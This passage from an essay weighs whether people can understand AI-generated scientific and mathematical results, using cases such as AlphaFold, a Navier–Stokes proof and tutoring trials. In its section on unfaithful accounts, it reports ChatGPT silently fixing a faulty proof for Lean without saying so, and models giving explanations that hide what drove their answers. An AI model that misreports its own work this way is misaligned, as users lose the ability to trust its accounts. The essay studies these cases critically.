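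Anyone who knows this can design the experiment with a pencil, see what removing a crystal would do, and see where the method stops working. With six paths, if three sets have no line in common, some of their lines can always be recombined into another set that mixes the properties. This extra set spoils the intended state unless the physicists make the unwanted contributions cancel.

Melvin was a search program, not a trained model, so there was no neural network to interpret. The physicists still had to work out for themselves why its design succeeded and how to state the reason in a form that applied to many other experiments.

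### A simpler formula from AI

In a physics result from February 2026, an AI system did the simplifying. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists describe their collisions with amplitudes, numbers used to calculate how likely each outcome is. Textbook writers had often assumed that the amplitude is zero when a single gluon spins in the opposite sense to all the others. Alfredo Guevara, Alexandru Lupsasca, David Skinner, Andrew Strominger and Kevin Weil showed that it isn't zero when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way.

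The physicists had calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, but the expressions grew extremely fast as they added more gluons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions, found a pattern and proposed a short formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model worked for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and proved it. The physicists then confirmed that the formula agreed with a standard method that builds up amplitudes one gluon at a time, and that it behaved correctly when one gluon's energy approached zero.

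People can now calculate the amplitude for a new number of gluons without the enormous expressions. The formula needs special conditions that ordinary space and time don't provide. It is less clear why the answer is so simple. A similar question arose in 1986, when Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor proposed a one-line formula for a related kind of gluon amplitude. Physicists spent decades looking for the reasons behind it. Specialists can therefore know how to use a short formula immediately, long before anyone can explain it.

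### AlphaFold

AlphaFold's predictions have been far more useful to scientists than any formula in this section, but people have learned much less from it about its subject. Brinkmann and colleagues use it as their example of a machine discovery that people can't learn, because its success hasn't given people new intuitions about how proteins fold.

People partly understand why AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape. It compares the protein with related ones from many species. If two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together, they are probably in contact in the folded protein, because a change in one has to suit the other. Biologists used this principle before AlphaFold. It helps explain why the shape can be predicted from sequences, but not how physical forces fold the chain into that shape.

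Researchers can test whether a model has learned why proteins fold as they do by checking what it predicts when a protein is changed. In 2022, Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters gave AlphaFold proteins with one amino acid altered, choosing changes that experiments had shown to disrupt the structure. AlphaFold still predicted roughly the normal shape. A model that represented the forces holding a protein together should have done better.

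People can learn about biology from AlphaFold's predictions without knowing how it makes them. A biologist who sees from a predicted structure that a drug molecule fits into a pocket in a protein can explain why the drug blocks that protein, and can suggest a change that would make the drug fit better. The explanation depends on the predicted structure being right, which experiments can check.

### Which cases amount to understanding

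The table compares what people can do in each case with the four abilities that show understanding. "Untested" means the studies didn't examine that ability.

| Case | Explain why | Transfer to new cases | Answer what-if questions | See where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | In single positions | Partly | Untested | Untested |
| Go after AlphaGo | Untested | Yes, in the opening | Untested without a program | Untested |
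| Brinkmann's network strategy | About 30–50% of players | Yes | Untested | Untested |
| Gravity from solar-system data | Yes, from earlier physics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantum-optics designs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gluon formula | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protein folding, from AlphaFold | No | No | No | Partly, from experiments |

The quantum-optics designs are the only case in which people clearly gained all four abilities and learned something new. People also have all four abilities with the law of gravitation, but physicists recognised it because they had known it for more than three centuries. The gluon formula comes close, and specialists may yet find out why it is so simple.

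In these three cases, people ended up with an arrangement or a formula that fits on a page. Chess and Go programs give moves, and AlphaFold gives shapes, but whatever produced them stays in the network. Premise 3 of the simplification argument is therefore harder to apply to models than to proofs, because a correct proof always contains an argument that someone could try to simplify, while an accurate model may contain only a patchwork like the one in Vafa's study. In that case, scientists would do better to look for a theory by studying the orbits rather than the model.

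## Whether a simplified account gives understanding back

According to premise 5 of the simplification argument, people who learn a simple account of an AI result understand that result. This could be false even if the account is clear and its readers work hard, because the account may not explain the result.

### Accounts that do not match the result

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem consists of a 166-page paper and a proof in Lean. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), OpenAI's agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages over 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the arguments differ, so readers can't assume that the Lean proof confirms the paper.

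One difference is in a lemma about an equation whose solution depends on a given function F. Controlling m derivatives of the solution takes m + 4 derivatives of F in the paper and m + 5 in the Lean version. Both proofs split the functions into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, and show that the waves' sizes have a finite sum. Solving the equation can magnify a wave by a factor of about |k|, the length of k, while each extra derivative of F lowers the bound on the wave's size by a similar factor. Four extra derivatives therefore give a bound of about 1/|k|³. The number of pairs with length close to r grows like r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a bound of 1/|k|⁴ instead, which requires a fifth derivative.

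The two versions also bound the effect of pressure differently. The paper relies on a published theorem about certain operators, whereas the Lean proof uses a more elementary argument and gives a different bound.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and the Lean proof still establishes the theorem. But the paper's steps need to be checked separately, because anyone who learned a faulty lemma from it would have a wrong explanation of why the theorem holds.

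Such mismatches arise easily. An AI system starts from a written proof, drafts Lean code and revises it until Lean accepts it, and nothing in this process tests whether the code follows the original reasoning. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user who checked only whether Lean accepted the code would think the faulty proof was sound.

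A translation can change the statement too. Suppose a textbook refers to the smallest whole number that is not the sum of two whole numbers. There is no such number, because n = n + 0. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean will accept a theorem about this non-existent number. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 textbooks into Lean. Meta had reported that 56 percent of the statements in one book were accurate, but one critic could not find any that were.

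Distillation usually goes the other way, from code to prose, but somebody still has to check that the prose matches the code. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program could do this for every possible text, because no program can even tell in general whether a mathematical definition refers to anything. People can still check a single paper, as the three of them did for two estimates, though they found it delicate and very slow.

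Explanations of trained models can be similarly unfaithful. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total, and another calculated that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

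The school method of addition is a good explanation of why 36 + 59 is 95, even though it is a false account of what the model did. A simplified account has to explain the result, not how a machine found it. If it contains a proof that people can check, it can differ completely from the original. Newman's short proof of the prime number theorem, for example, is accepted even though it doesn't follow Hadamard's. Similarly, a formula that people extract from a model doesn't have to match the model's workings if its predictions agree with new observations.

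This reply fails when the evidence for the result lies in the original. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will have a stroke, and a doctor explains the prediction by the patient's blood pressure. If the prediction actually depended on which hospital took the scan, the doctor will trust the model in the wrong cases. So the explanation has to be true of the model, unless blood pressure alone predicts strokes equally well. Similarly, Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann hypothesis leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved, and a reader who relies on the Lean code for them needs to know that each one matches something the code proves.

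### The feeling of understanding

Readers may feel that they understand a correct account when they don't. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a full causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They then rated themselves again.

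People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was greater for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people partly confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. Mathematicians could make this mistake about a theorem they use every week. Reading an explanation may not help. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reviews evidence that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, because they assume that if they can follow the explanation at one level, they also understand the level below.

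*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) applies this work to scientists who use AI. It cites experiments in which people reported understanding a phenomenon better after merely hearing that scientists understood it. People who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew. Scientists can also mistake a model that predicts well for an explanation. Messeri and Crockett fear a phase of science "in which we produce more but understand less".

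Their argument is a particular problem for premise 5 because people prefer simple, broad and quantitative explanations, which make them feel that they understand whether or not they do. Distillation aims to produce such explanations, so the better a distillation reads, the weaker its readers' confidence is as evidence that they understand.

Most of these participants were laypeople or students, but experts are susceptible too. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes a gambling question that Isaac Newton answered in the 1690s: which is most likely, at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, or at least three from eighteen? Newton correctly calculated that the first is most likely (the chances are about 67, 62 and 60 percent). He also offered an explanation in words, roughly that a player who needs two sixes will often throw one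 and win nothing.

Newton's explanation leaves out how the target compares with the average. It would apply equally well to a game in which players need even numbers instead of sixes, since a player who needs two can still throw one and win nothing. But in that game the order is reversed. The chance of at least one even number from six dice is 98.4 percent, and the chance of at least two from twelve is 99.7 percent. Six dice show one six on average and twelve show two, so in the original game the target is the average, and the chance of reaching it falls towards one half as the number of dice grows. With even numbers, the averages are three and six, far above the targets, and falling so far short becomes less likely with more dice.

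An illusion of this kind is an easier problem than a result that nobody can simplify. Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered their mistake within one session, just by trying to explain. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also lowers people's estimates of how well they understand unrelated things. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, adds that every scientific explanation is incomplete, so an incomplete one is not an illusion if scientists know it is provisional. Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers commit to a prediction before they see the data. A reader of Newton's explanation who had to predict the result for even numbers, and then calculated it, would have found the flaw in a few minutes.

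### Learning by doing the work

Cohn's more basic objection is that nobody can understand anything deeply by passively absorbing it, however good the teacher, tutor, book or video. These can point people in the right direction, but people then have to question, explore and reconstruct the ideas for themselves. That is why mathematics courses set problems. Cohn writes that a discovery is "just words on a page" if a community never does this work on it.

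This fits the earlier cases of people who understand something as soon as they hear it, since a topologist who follows one of Thurston's explanations in two minutes has already spent years doing the work. In Olah and Carter's arithmetic, distillation reduces the hours each reader needs, but if Cohn is right, it can't reduce them to zero.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when AI takes over some of the work. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio and were told to finish as fast as possible. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

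The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in a hundred. InfoQ (2026) gives the averages as 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without, though 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

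Results varied widely within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check and repair their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
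| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people who asked for explanations did about as well as those who had no AI. The last row is the closest to studying an AI proof, since those two people started with a finished product and asked how it worked. But two people are far too few to support a conclusion, and because everyone in the table chose their own approach, those who asked good questions may have been better learners already. These programmers were also trying to finish quickly, whereas someone who studies a distillation wants to learn.

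Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared two kinds of AI help in a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. The pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, or without AI. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the hints version scored 127 percent higher. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hints version scored about the same as the group without AI, despite their much higher practice marks.

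In 2025 Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues reported a trial at Harvard in which 194 physics students took one lesson from an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around active exercises. Half the students had the tutor first, and half had the class first. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and spent about 49 minutes instead of 60. The tutor made students work through problems one step at a time, so this result supports Cohn as much as it supports AI.

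Professional mathematicians report benefits too. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) says he values AI most for helping him better understand ideas that interest him. Mathematicians can test their sense of understanding more rigorously than most people can, but Baker's report is still an impression.

The Harvard instructors and Turkish teachers understood the material, so they could write out solutions for the tutor to follow or supply the hints. Nobody could do this for an AI proof that no person understands. The trials are therefore good evidence that AI can help spread an account that some people already understand, but they don't test whether an AI tutor can teach a result when nobody can notice the tutor's mistakes.

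### Whether the author has to be human

If an AI system writes the simplified account, no person needs to have understood the result beforehand. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) gives a reason to think this could work. Letovsky's doctoral thesis in the 1980s studied how people understand computer programs, based partly on transcripts of programmers thinking aloud. Programmers recognise familiar patterns, or motifs. For example, a beginner sees code that goes through a list, adds up the numbers, counts them and divides, while an experienced programmer sees an average. Letovsky built a system that searched a program for motifs from a library and replaced each one with a short reference to that motif.

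Letovsky suggests that proofs work similarly, and that one measure of a proof's comprehensibility might be its length relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. Anything already in the library doesn't count toward that length, so an author can shorten a proof by using concepts from the library or adding new ones to it. AI systems can do this rewriting, and the measure doesn't depend on who does it.

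This improves on Chaitin's idea that understanding is compression, because it takes account of what readers already know. But it works only if people learn the library as well as store it on a computer. Suppose an AI system shortens a 10,000-line proof to 500 lines by adding 3,000 lines of new definitions. A reader who doesn't know the definitions has to read 3,500 lines. If the same definitions shorten ten such proofs equally well, the reader has to read 8,000 lines for all ten instead of 100,000. If each proof comes with 3,000 lines of its own definitions, the total is 35,000, and the definitions learned for one proof don't help with the next. Letovsky allows that insight may be something more than comprehensibility.

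Present AI systems are also poor at emphasising what matters. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) complains that they spend several paragraphs on elementary details and hide the key point in a turn of phrase. He adds that polished writing can make a gap harder to notice. He asks two or three other models what is wrong with an argument and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat agreement among the models as independent confirmation, because they tend to make related mistakes. Cohn likewise finds AI solutions cryptic and poorly motivated. Better models may well fix these problems.

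A good account of a result by a human author would still have one advantage over an equally good one by an AI system. It would guarantee that at least one person understands the result, because people can't write a good account of something they don't understand. Shiffrin and colleagues list two illusions that can occur together: the person explaining believes that the audience understands, and the audience believes that the explanation is correct and complete. Readers of an AI-written account may all assume that some specialist understands the result when nobody does.

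Examining the readers of a simplified account shows whether it restores understanding. If they have the four abilities, they understand the result, regardless of who wrote the account. Heidari and Mohseni would also want the community to keep its skills without depending on a particular AI system. For distillation, some people should therefore still be able to write such accounts themselves.

### Testing a distillation

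A trial could compare a new account with the best existing one. Researchers would recruit graduate students who know the background but not the result, assign them at random to one account or the other, and give both groups the same study time. Everyone would then answer the same questions without AI. People who had no part in writing either account should set the questions and publish the marking scheme in advance.

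Shen and Tamkin's experience shows how much care this takes. They went through five versions of their quiz. In one pilot study, participants worked out answers from the wording of other questions, so the researchers spread the quiz over several pages. In an earlier pilot, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

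The questions should cover all four abilities. Newton's explanation of the dice problem is a good test case because the right answers are easy to calculate. The table shows how a reader who had learned only that explanation would do.

| Ability | Question | Answer from Newton's explanation | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain why | Why is one six from six dice likelier than two from twelve? | A player who needs two may throw one and win nothing | Both targets equal the average, and with more dice the chance of reaching the average falls towards one half |
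| Transfer to new cases | Is four sixes from 24 dice less likely still? | Yes | Yes |
| Answer what-if questions | What if players need even numbers? | One from six is still likelier | Two from twelve is likelier |
| See where it fails | When does the order of the first two games reverse? | Never | When each die succeeds more than about 22 percent of the time |

A lenient examiner might accept the first answer, and the second is correct, so only the last two questions reveal the problem. Researchers should report a separate score for each ability, because an average could hide the failure they are looking for.

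A good way to test the fourth ability for a long proof is to give readers a copy with one false step and ask them to find it. For a theory extracted from a scientific model, the what-if questions can be about experiments nobody has done yet, and researchers can then run the experiments to check readers' answers. Researchers could also ask readers to rate their understanding before and after the test, as Rozenblit and Keil did, and test them again some months later.

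Readers' results would help authors improve the account as well as judge it. If readers do well on everything except new cases, the account probably needs more exercises. If they explain more fluently than the comparison group but do no better when the conditions change, they have learned a more persuasive story, and the finding it explains still belongs in the backlog.

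## Using results before anyone understands them

People can use a result before anyone understands it. Doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they worked, and their experience suggests when such ignorance is harmless and when it is dangerous.

### Anaesthesia and metformin

*Touch, light, wounding* recounts that the dentist William Morton first demonstrated ether in public on 16 October 1846, during an operation in Boston to remove a tumour from a patient's neck. Surgeons could then attempt operations that patients could not have endured awake. Anaesthesia became essential to medicine without a sound theory of how the drugs work at the molecular level, according to *General Anesthetic Actions on GABAA Receptors*.

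For much of that time, doctors did have a simple theory. Around 1900, Meyer and Overton observed that anaesthetics that dissolve more easily in olive oil are stronger, which suggested that the drugs work by dissolving in the fatty parts of brain cells. The idea dominated for decades, but *Are volatile anesthetics neuroprotective or neurotoxic?* describes evidence against it. Some anaesthetics have mirror-image forms that dissolve equally well in fat but differ in strength. Researchers now think the drugs act on proteins. According to *Serotonin and beyond*, they have identified the main target of two injected anaesthetics, but how inhaled ones work is still not completely clear.

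Anaesthetists could work safely enough with a mistaken theory because they can see within minutes whether a patient is unconscious, and adjust the dose. It is harder to adjust for effects that are slow or hidden. Studies still conflict, for example, on whether anaesthetics harm or protect the developing brain, and *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* argues that resolving the conflict requires knowing the molecular mechanisms.

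Two relatives of the diabetes drug metformin are a clearer case of harm. Chemists first made metformin in 1922, and Jean Sterne revived interest in it in 1957. But it was weak, so doctors in Europe and the United States turned to the stronger phenformin and buformin (*Cellular and Molecular Mechanisms of Metformin Action*). These sometimes caused lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and most countries took them off the market in the 1970s. *Metformin-Associated Lactic Acidosis (MALA)* puts the rate for phenformin at up to two cases per 1,000 users. For metformin, *Metformin: From Diabetes to Cancer* gives about three to nine cases per 100,000 people a year.

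Later research explained much of the difference. Phenformin binds strongly to part of the machinery that cells use to burn fuel with oxygen, while metformin binds only weakly. Phenformin also stays in the body longer, with a half-life of 9 to 12 hours, compared with 6 for metformin (*Metformin: When Should We Fear Lactic Acidosis?*). After a day, up to a quarter of a phenformin dose is left, but only about a sixteenth of a metformin dose. Patients with poor kidney function, or with gene variants that slow the breakdown of phenformin, were at greater risk (*The Mechanism of Action of Biguanides*).

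If doctors had known this in 1960, they could have avoided giving those patients phenformin or chosen metformin instead. They might not have learned of the danger from a trial. If two users in 1,000 develop lactic acidosis in a year, there is a 37 percent chance that no cases will occur in a one-year trial with 500 patients. Knowing the mechanism would have given researchers a reason to measure acid in the blood before anyone fell ill.

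Not understanding how metformin works seems to have harmed its users much less, even though more than 150 million people take the drug each year. However, the United States approved it only in 1995, 37 years after Britain (*Understanding the benefit of metformin use in cancer treatment*). Phenformin's reputation may have contributed to the delay. If so, a better understanding of how the two drugs differ might have helped American patients sooner.

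### The case against waiting

If doctors had refused to use anaesthetics until someone explained how they worked, patients would have endured surgery without them for more than a century. The same reasoning applies to treatments that AI discovers. Suppose a new drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year and explaining how it works takes five years. If regulators withheld it until then, 50,000 people would die whom the drug could have saved, so waiting makes sense only if it prevents even greater harm. That is unlikely for a drug that has done well in large trials.

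Doctors can also use the drug while researchers study it. Their research still uses money and time that could have gone into finding another drug, but that loss is usually much smaller.

A different argument is that explaining discoveries to people could slow the AI systems that make them. Shalyt and colleagues raise this as a provocative possibility, in case some discoveries depend on mathematics that AI systems can share only with each other. A slowdown is most plausible if people insist on following each step before the next one begins, because studying a finished result need not delay further work. Shalyt and colleagues still favour explanation, because people find it harder to test an unexplained prediction or to tell where it will stop working. They also think people need explanations to direct AI towards kinds of discovery it can't yet make.

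### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2019) uses the title phrase for what builds up when people accept a machine's answers without looking for the theory behind them. Like "research debt", the term is an analogy to the code programmers write in a hurry. Zittrain thinks intellectual debt can be worth having, and would not refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works, but worries about who is keeping track of the total.

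A system without a theory can fail in ways nobody expects. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, and Google's image classifier identified it as guacamole. Another danger is that systems interact. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using automatic pricing for the same biology book. One set its price at 99.83 percent of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059 percent of the first's, so each round raised both prices by about 27 percent. Starting from $100, the price would pass $1.7 million after 41 rounds, roughly what the cheaper copy cost when a biologist noticed it.

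Both pricing rules were simple and caused trouble only in combination. Problems among opaque models that feed each other data would be much harder to trace. Drugs that work in unknown ways raise a similar problem, since 20 of them can form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all, far too many to test. Knowing how each drug works helps doctors guess which combinations are dangerous.

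Verified theorems don't carry this risk, because two correct theorems can't together imply a false statement, however obscure their proofs are. Intellectual debt is therefore a stronger reason to worry about AI models and medicines than about mathematics, where the main loss is understanding.

Zittrain also fears that companies with the most data will settle for answers without explanations, so the intellectual debt will grow where academics can't see it. He proposes a kind of public balance sheet that records where people rely on unexplained answers, along with independent copies of important data and algorithms for researchers to study.

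### Whether an unintelligible discovery can be used

Matthew Carter, a computational biologist, uses the term "legibility problem" for the risk that people won't be able to understand the scientific knowledge AI produces. The problem concerns the output of AI systems more than their inner workings. Carter concludes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed", because a discovery has to pass through laboratories, clinics and regulators before it becomes a treatment.

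If interpreting a discovery means explaining why it works, anaesthesia and metformin refute the claim. Carter anticipates the metformin example and replies that the drug emerged from a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine through animal studies to clinical trials, and that AI-generated science may lack such a chain. But doctors could test a drug from an AI system in the same clinical trials, because a trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't, regardless of where the idea for the drug came from.

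The claim is much more convincing if interpretation means knowing what a discovery is and what to do with it. In 1846 surgeons didn't know how ether worked, but they knew what it was, how to give it and what result to look for. If an AI system recommended changing 400 genes at once to improve a quantity for which people have no concept, nobody could design a trial, because nobody could say what would count as success. Carter also fears that useful discoveries will be lost in the volume of AI output, which could happen even if each one were easy to understand. Before a treatment can reach patients, people need a clear statement of what it does and how to use it, but they can look for the mechanism later.

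Cohn goes further and argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. Ether is a counterexample, since it was useful long before anyone understood it. The claim fits mathematics better, because a theorem is often useful only to people who can see how to apply it.

### Tao's warning

In mathematics, an unexplained result might do damage even if nobody relies on it. Terence Tao explained how on 3 September 2026, using the Navier–Stokes problem as his example. Engineers and forecasters already simulate fluids well, so a solution would change little for them. Mathematicians valued the problem for the ideas they expected to find while solving it. Tao feared a mainly AI-generated solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances", as quoted in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*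 (2026). Five days later OpenAI announced its solution. According to Quanta Magazine, a group of 10,000 AI agents had found it.

Tao (2026) compared good open problems to drinking water, which can run short even in a country surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent endless new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of π. But most are too easy, hopelessly hard or unconnected to anything else, so people would learn nothing from working on them.

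Fermat's Last Theorem shows the value of a good proof. The theorem has few uses, but Wiles proved it by establishing a deep link between two areas of number theory, and mathematicians have built on that link ever since. If a machine had certified the theorem in 1980 with an unreadable proof, fewer people might have looked for the link.

People can still look for a readable solution after an opaque one has been found, as mathematicians have done with the four-colour theorem for half a century. The opaque solution does damage mostly by weakening their motive to search. Fewer people will spend ten years on a problem if they can no longer be the first to solve it, unless their colleagues give similar credit for the first proof that people can understand.

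Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had an AI proof about fluids that Lean accepted, but Buckmaster called its English explanation barely readable. The two men were still working through the proof step by step, writing an explanation that other researchers could follow, when OpenAI announced its own solution. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard rumours of their work and then concentrated its effort on a stronger result, although it already had a team on the problem.

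Tao warned that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas if a mere rumour can set off such an effort (quoted in Willison, 2026). Distilling OpenAI's proof would recover the ideas in it, but not ideas that people kept secret or would have found by another route. On 11 September, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about how AI companies' aims differ from mathematicians'. Tao posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

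### Rules for using unexplained results

Heidari and Mohseni accept that people will use results they don't understand and propose rules for doing so. They begin with a two-part test for deciding whether to hand a research task to AI.

1. The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so in future.
2. Accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes.

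How much of a study scientists can delegate to AI depends on where the understanding comes from in that kind of research. In a systematic review, an AI system can find and screen the papers, because researchers gain most of their understanding by combining the findings. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the participants is the method, so replacing the researcher would change the research. Scientists can delegate most of the work of checking what they already understand, but a named author must answer for each conclusion.

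Heidari and Mohseni try to rely on rules that other people can check. Examiners, reviewers and colleagues can ask a scientist to defend an interpretation without AI, but nobody can see whether the scientist formed it before asking an AI system for one.

They follow Dellsén more than Bird in treating a verified result as only potential progress until people understand it. A paper that reports an AI-found result should state whether any person can explain why it holds, and a paper whose argument depends on an unexplained result should disclose this. Funders and universities should treat explaining results as research in its own right. Researchers should prioritize explaining results whose failure would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, results that many others depend on, and results that affect decisions about what science should pursue.

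Medicine already has labels like this. The FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016) explains that US rules require manufacturers to state in the prescribing information when nobody knows how a drug works. Manufacturers must also avoid speculative claims about untested mechanisms. A similar rule would be useful for AI results, since a language model can easily write a fluent explanation that is wrong.

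Number theorists also have a version of the disclosure rule. For decades they labelled theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis. They could now label such theorems as relying on a result that is verified but not yet understood.

These labels would become less informative as unexplained results spread. If 5 percent of the results in a field are unexplained and a typical paper relies on 20 results chosen at random, about 64 percent of papers would need the label. Readers would soon ignore it unless it also stated which unexplained result the paper used and what would go wrong without that result. A yes-or-no label also can't show partial understanding. For the Riemann hypothesis, a useful label would identify the upper limit as the part still unexplained.

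A theorem that several independent proof checkers have accepted is very unlikely to be wrong, so under the priority rule, the possible harm from an error gives almost no reason to explain it. By that criterion, explaining an opaque model that sets drug doses would be a much higher priority than explaining a checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians would have to justify explaining the proof by how much other work depends on the hypothesis, or by the value of understanding it.

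### Their replies to two objections

The first objection is that insisting on human-led research could delay a cure. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their rules only determine which results count as understood and don't restrict which treatments doctors may use. Doctors could use a drug that works in trials while researchers study it, as they did with anaesthetics and still do with lithium. They add that using results nobody understands makes people less able to foresee and correct the consequences. In the extreme case, humanity's survival may depend on being able to rebuild or replace the systems it relies on.

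In exceptional emergencies, they would let AI take over investigation and interpretation completely. People would have to make that decision democratically and disclose it, and accountable people would still choose the aims. Explaining the results would take priority afterwards. They concede that this still has a cost, since money spent explaining one treatment can't be spent finding another.

The reply about treatments is convincing, but it is hard to reconcile with the first part of their test, which allows delegation only if the community can still understand the resulting claims. Nearly any AI proof passes if "can" means that people might understand it eventually. But if people must be able to explain the proof when it appears, the search for the Riemann proof failed the test, even though the labelling rules were written on the assumption that such results will keep arriving. The emergency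 procedure also needs to be fast. If infections double every week, they grow 256-fold during an eight-week decision. Governments could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance on what counts as an emergency.

The second objection is that science has always lost understanding. Few researchers could calculate by hand what their statistical software calculates, and science has survived. Heidari and Mohseni argue that specialists usually kept the understanding that others gave up, and that earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results. Even in the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, people had designed the strategy and could understand the program. AI can carry out the whole research cycle, including the criticism that would otherwise help people notice mistakes.

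This answer works for statistical software but not for medicine, where even specialists couldn't explain anaesthesia. Doctors used it for generations anyway, and they kept the ability to test a drug, watch its effects and stop using it. That suggests a community can tolerate many unexplained results if it keeps those skills, and that losing the people who can check AI's work would be worse than a large backlog of results to explain.

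Heidari and Mohseni also judge a practice by whether it moves the community towards or away from understanding. In the backlog model, a field can understand more results every year while the share it understands falls, and they don't say which way such a field is moving. They also acknowledge that scientific norms can't bind AI companies in the same way as they bind researchers.

### What to value when proofs are cheap

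Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about what would be left for people to do. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues against reserving some problems for people. He says cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI would not refuse to use it just to keep the experience of running experiments. He thinks mathematics, too, should increase public knowledge and understanding, and that making the work rewarding for researchers is not a reason to exclude AI. In his view, excluding AI from a problem deprives the public of something unless the problem has no public value, in which case it is unclear why anyone should fund work on it.

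Tao's warning suggests a third possibility, that a problem's main value lies in the ideas people develop while working on it. Juhász replies that solved problems usually lead to deeper questions, and will now do so faster. But he means AI proofs that people can read and generalise. The comparison with cancer also works less well for an unreadable proof, because most theorems in pure mathematics, unlike a cure, do little for people who don't understand them.

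In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) call a Lean proof on its own an "answer" and reserve "solution" for a proof that people can also understand. They deny that even solutions would finish mathematics the way some people think computers have finished chess. Mathematicians also create concepts, connect distant subjects, ask new questions and teach. But AI may become good at much of this too. Juhász expects that it might soon be able to build theories, and then pointing to these other valuable activities would not by itself explain why people should do them.

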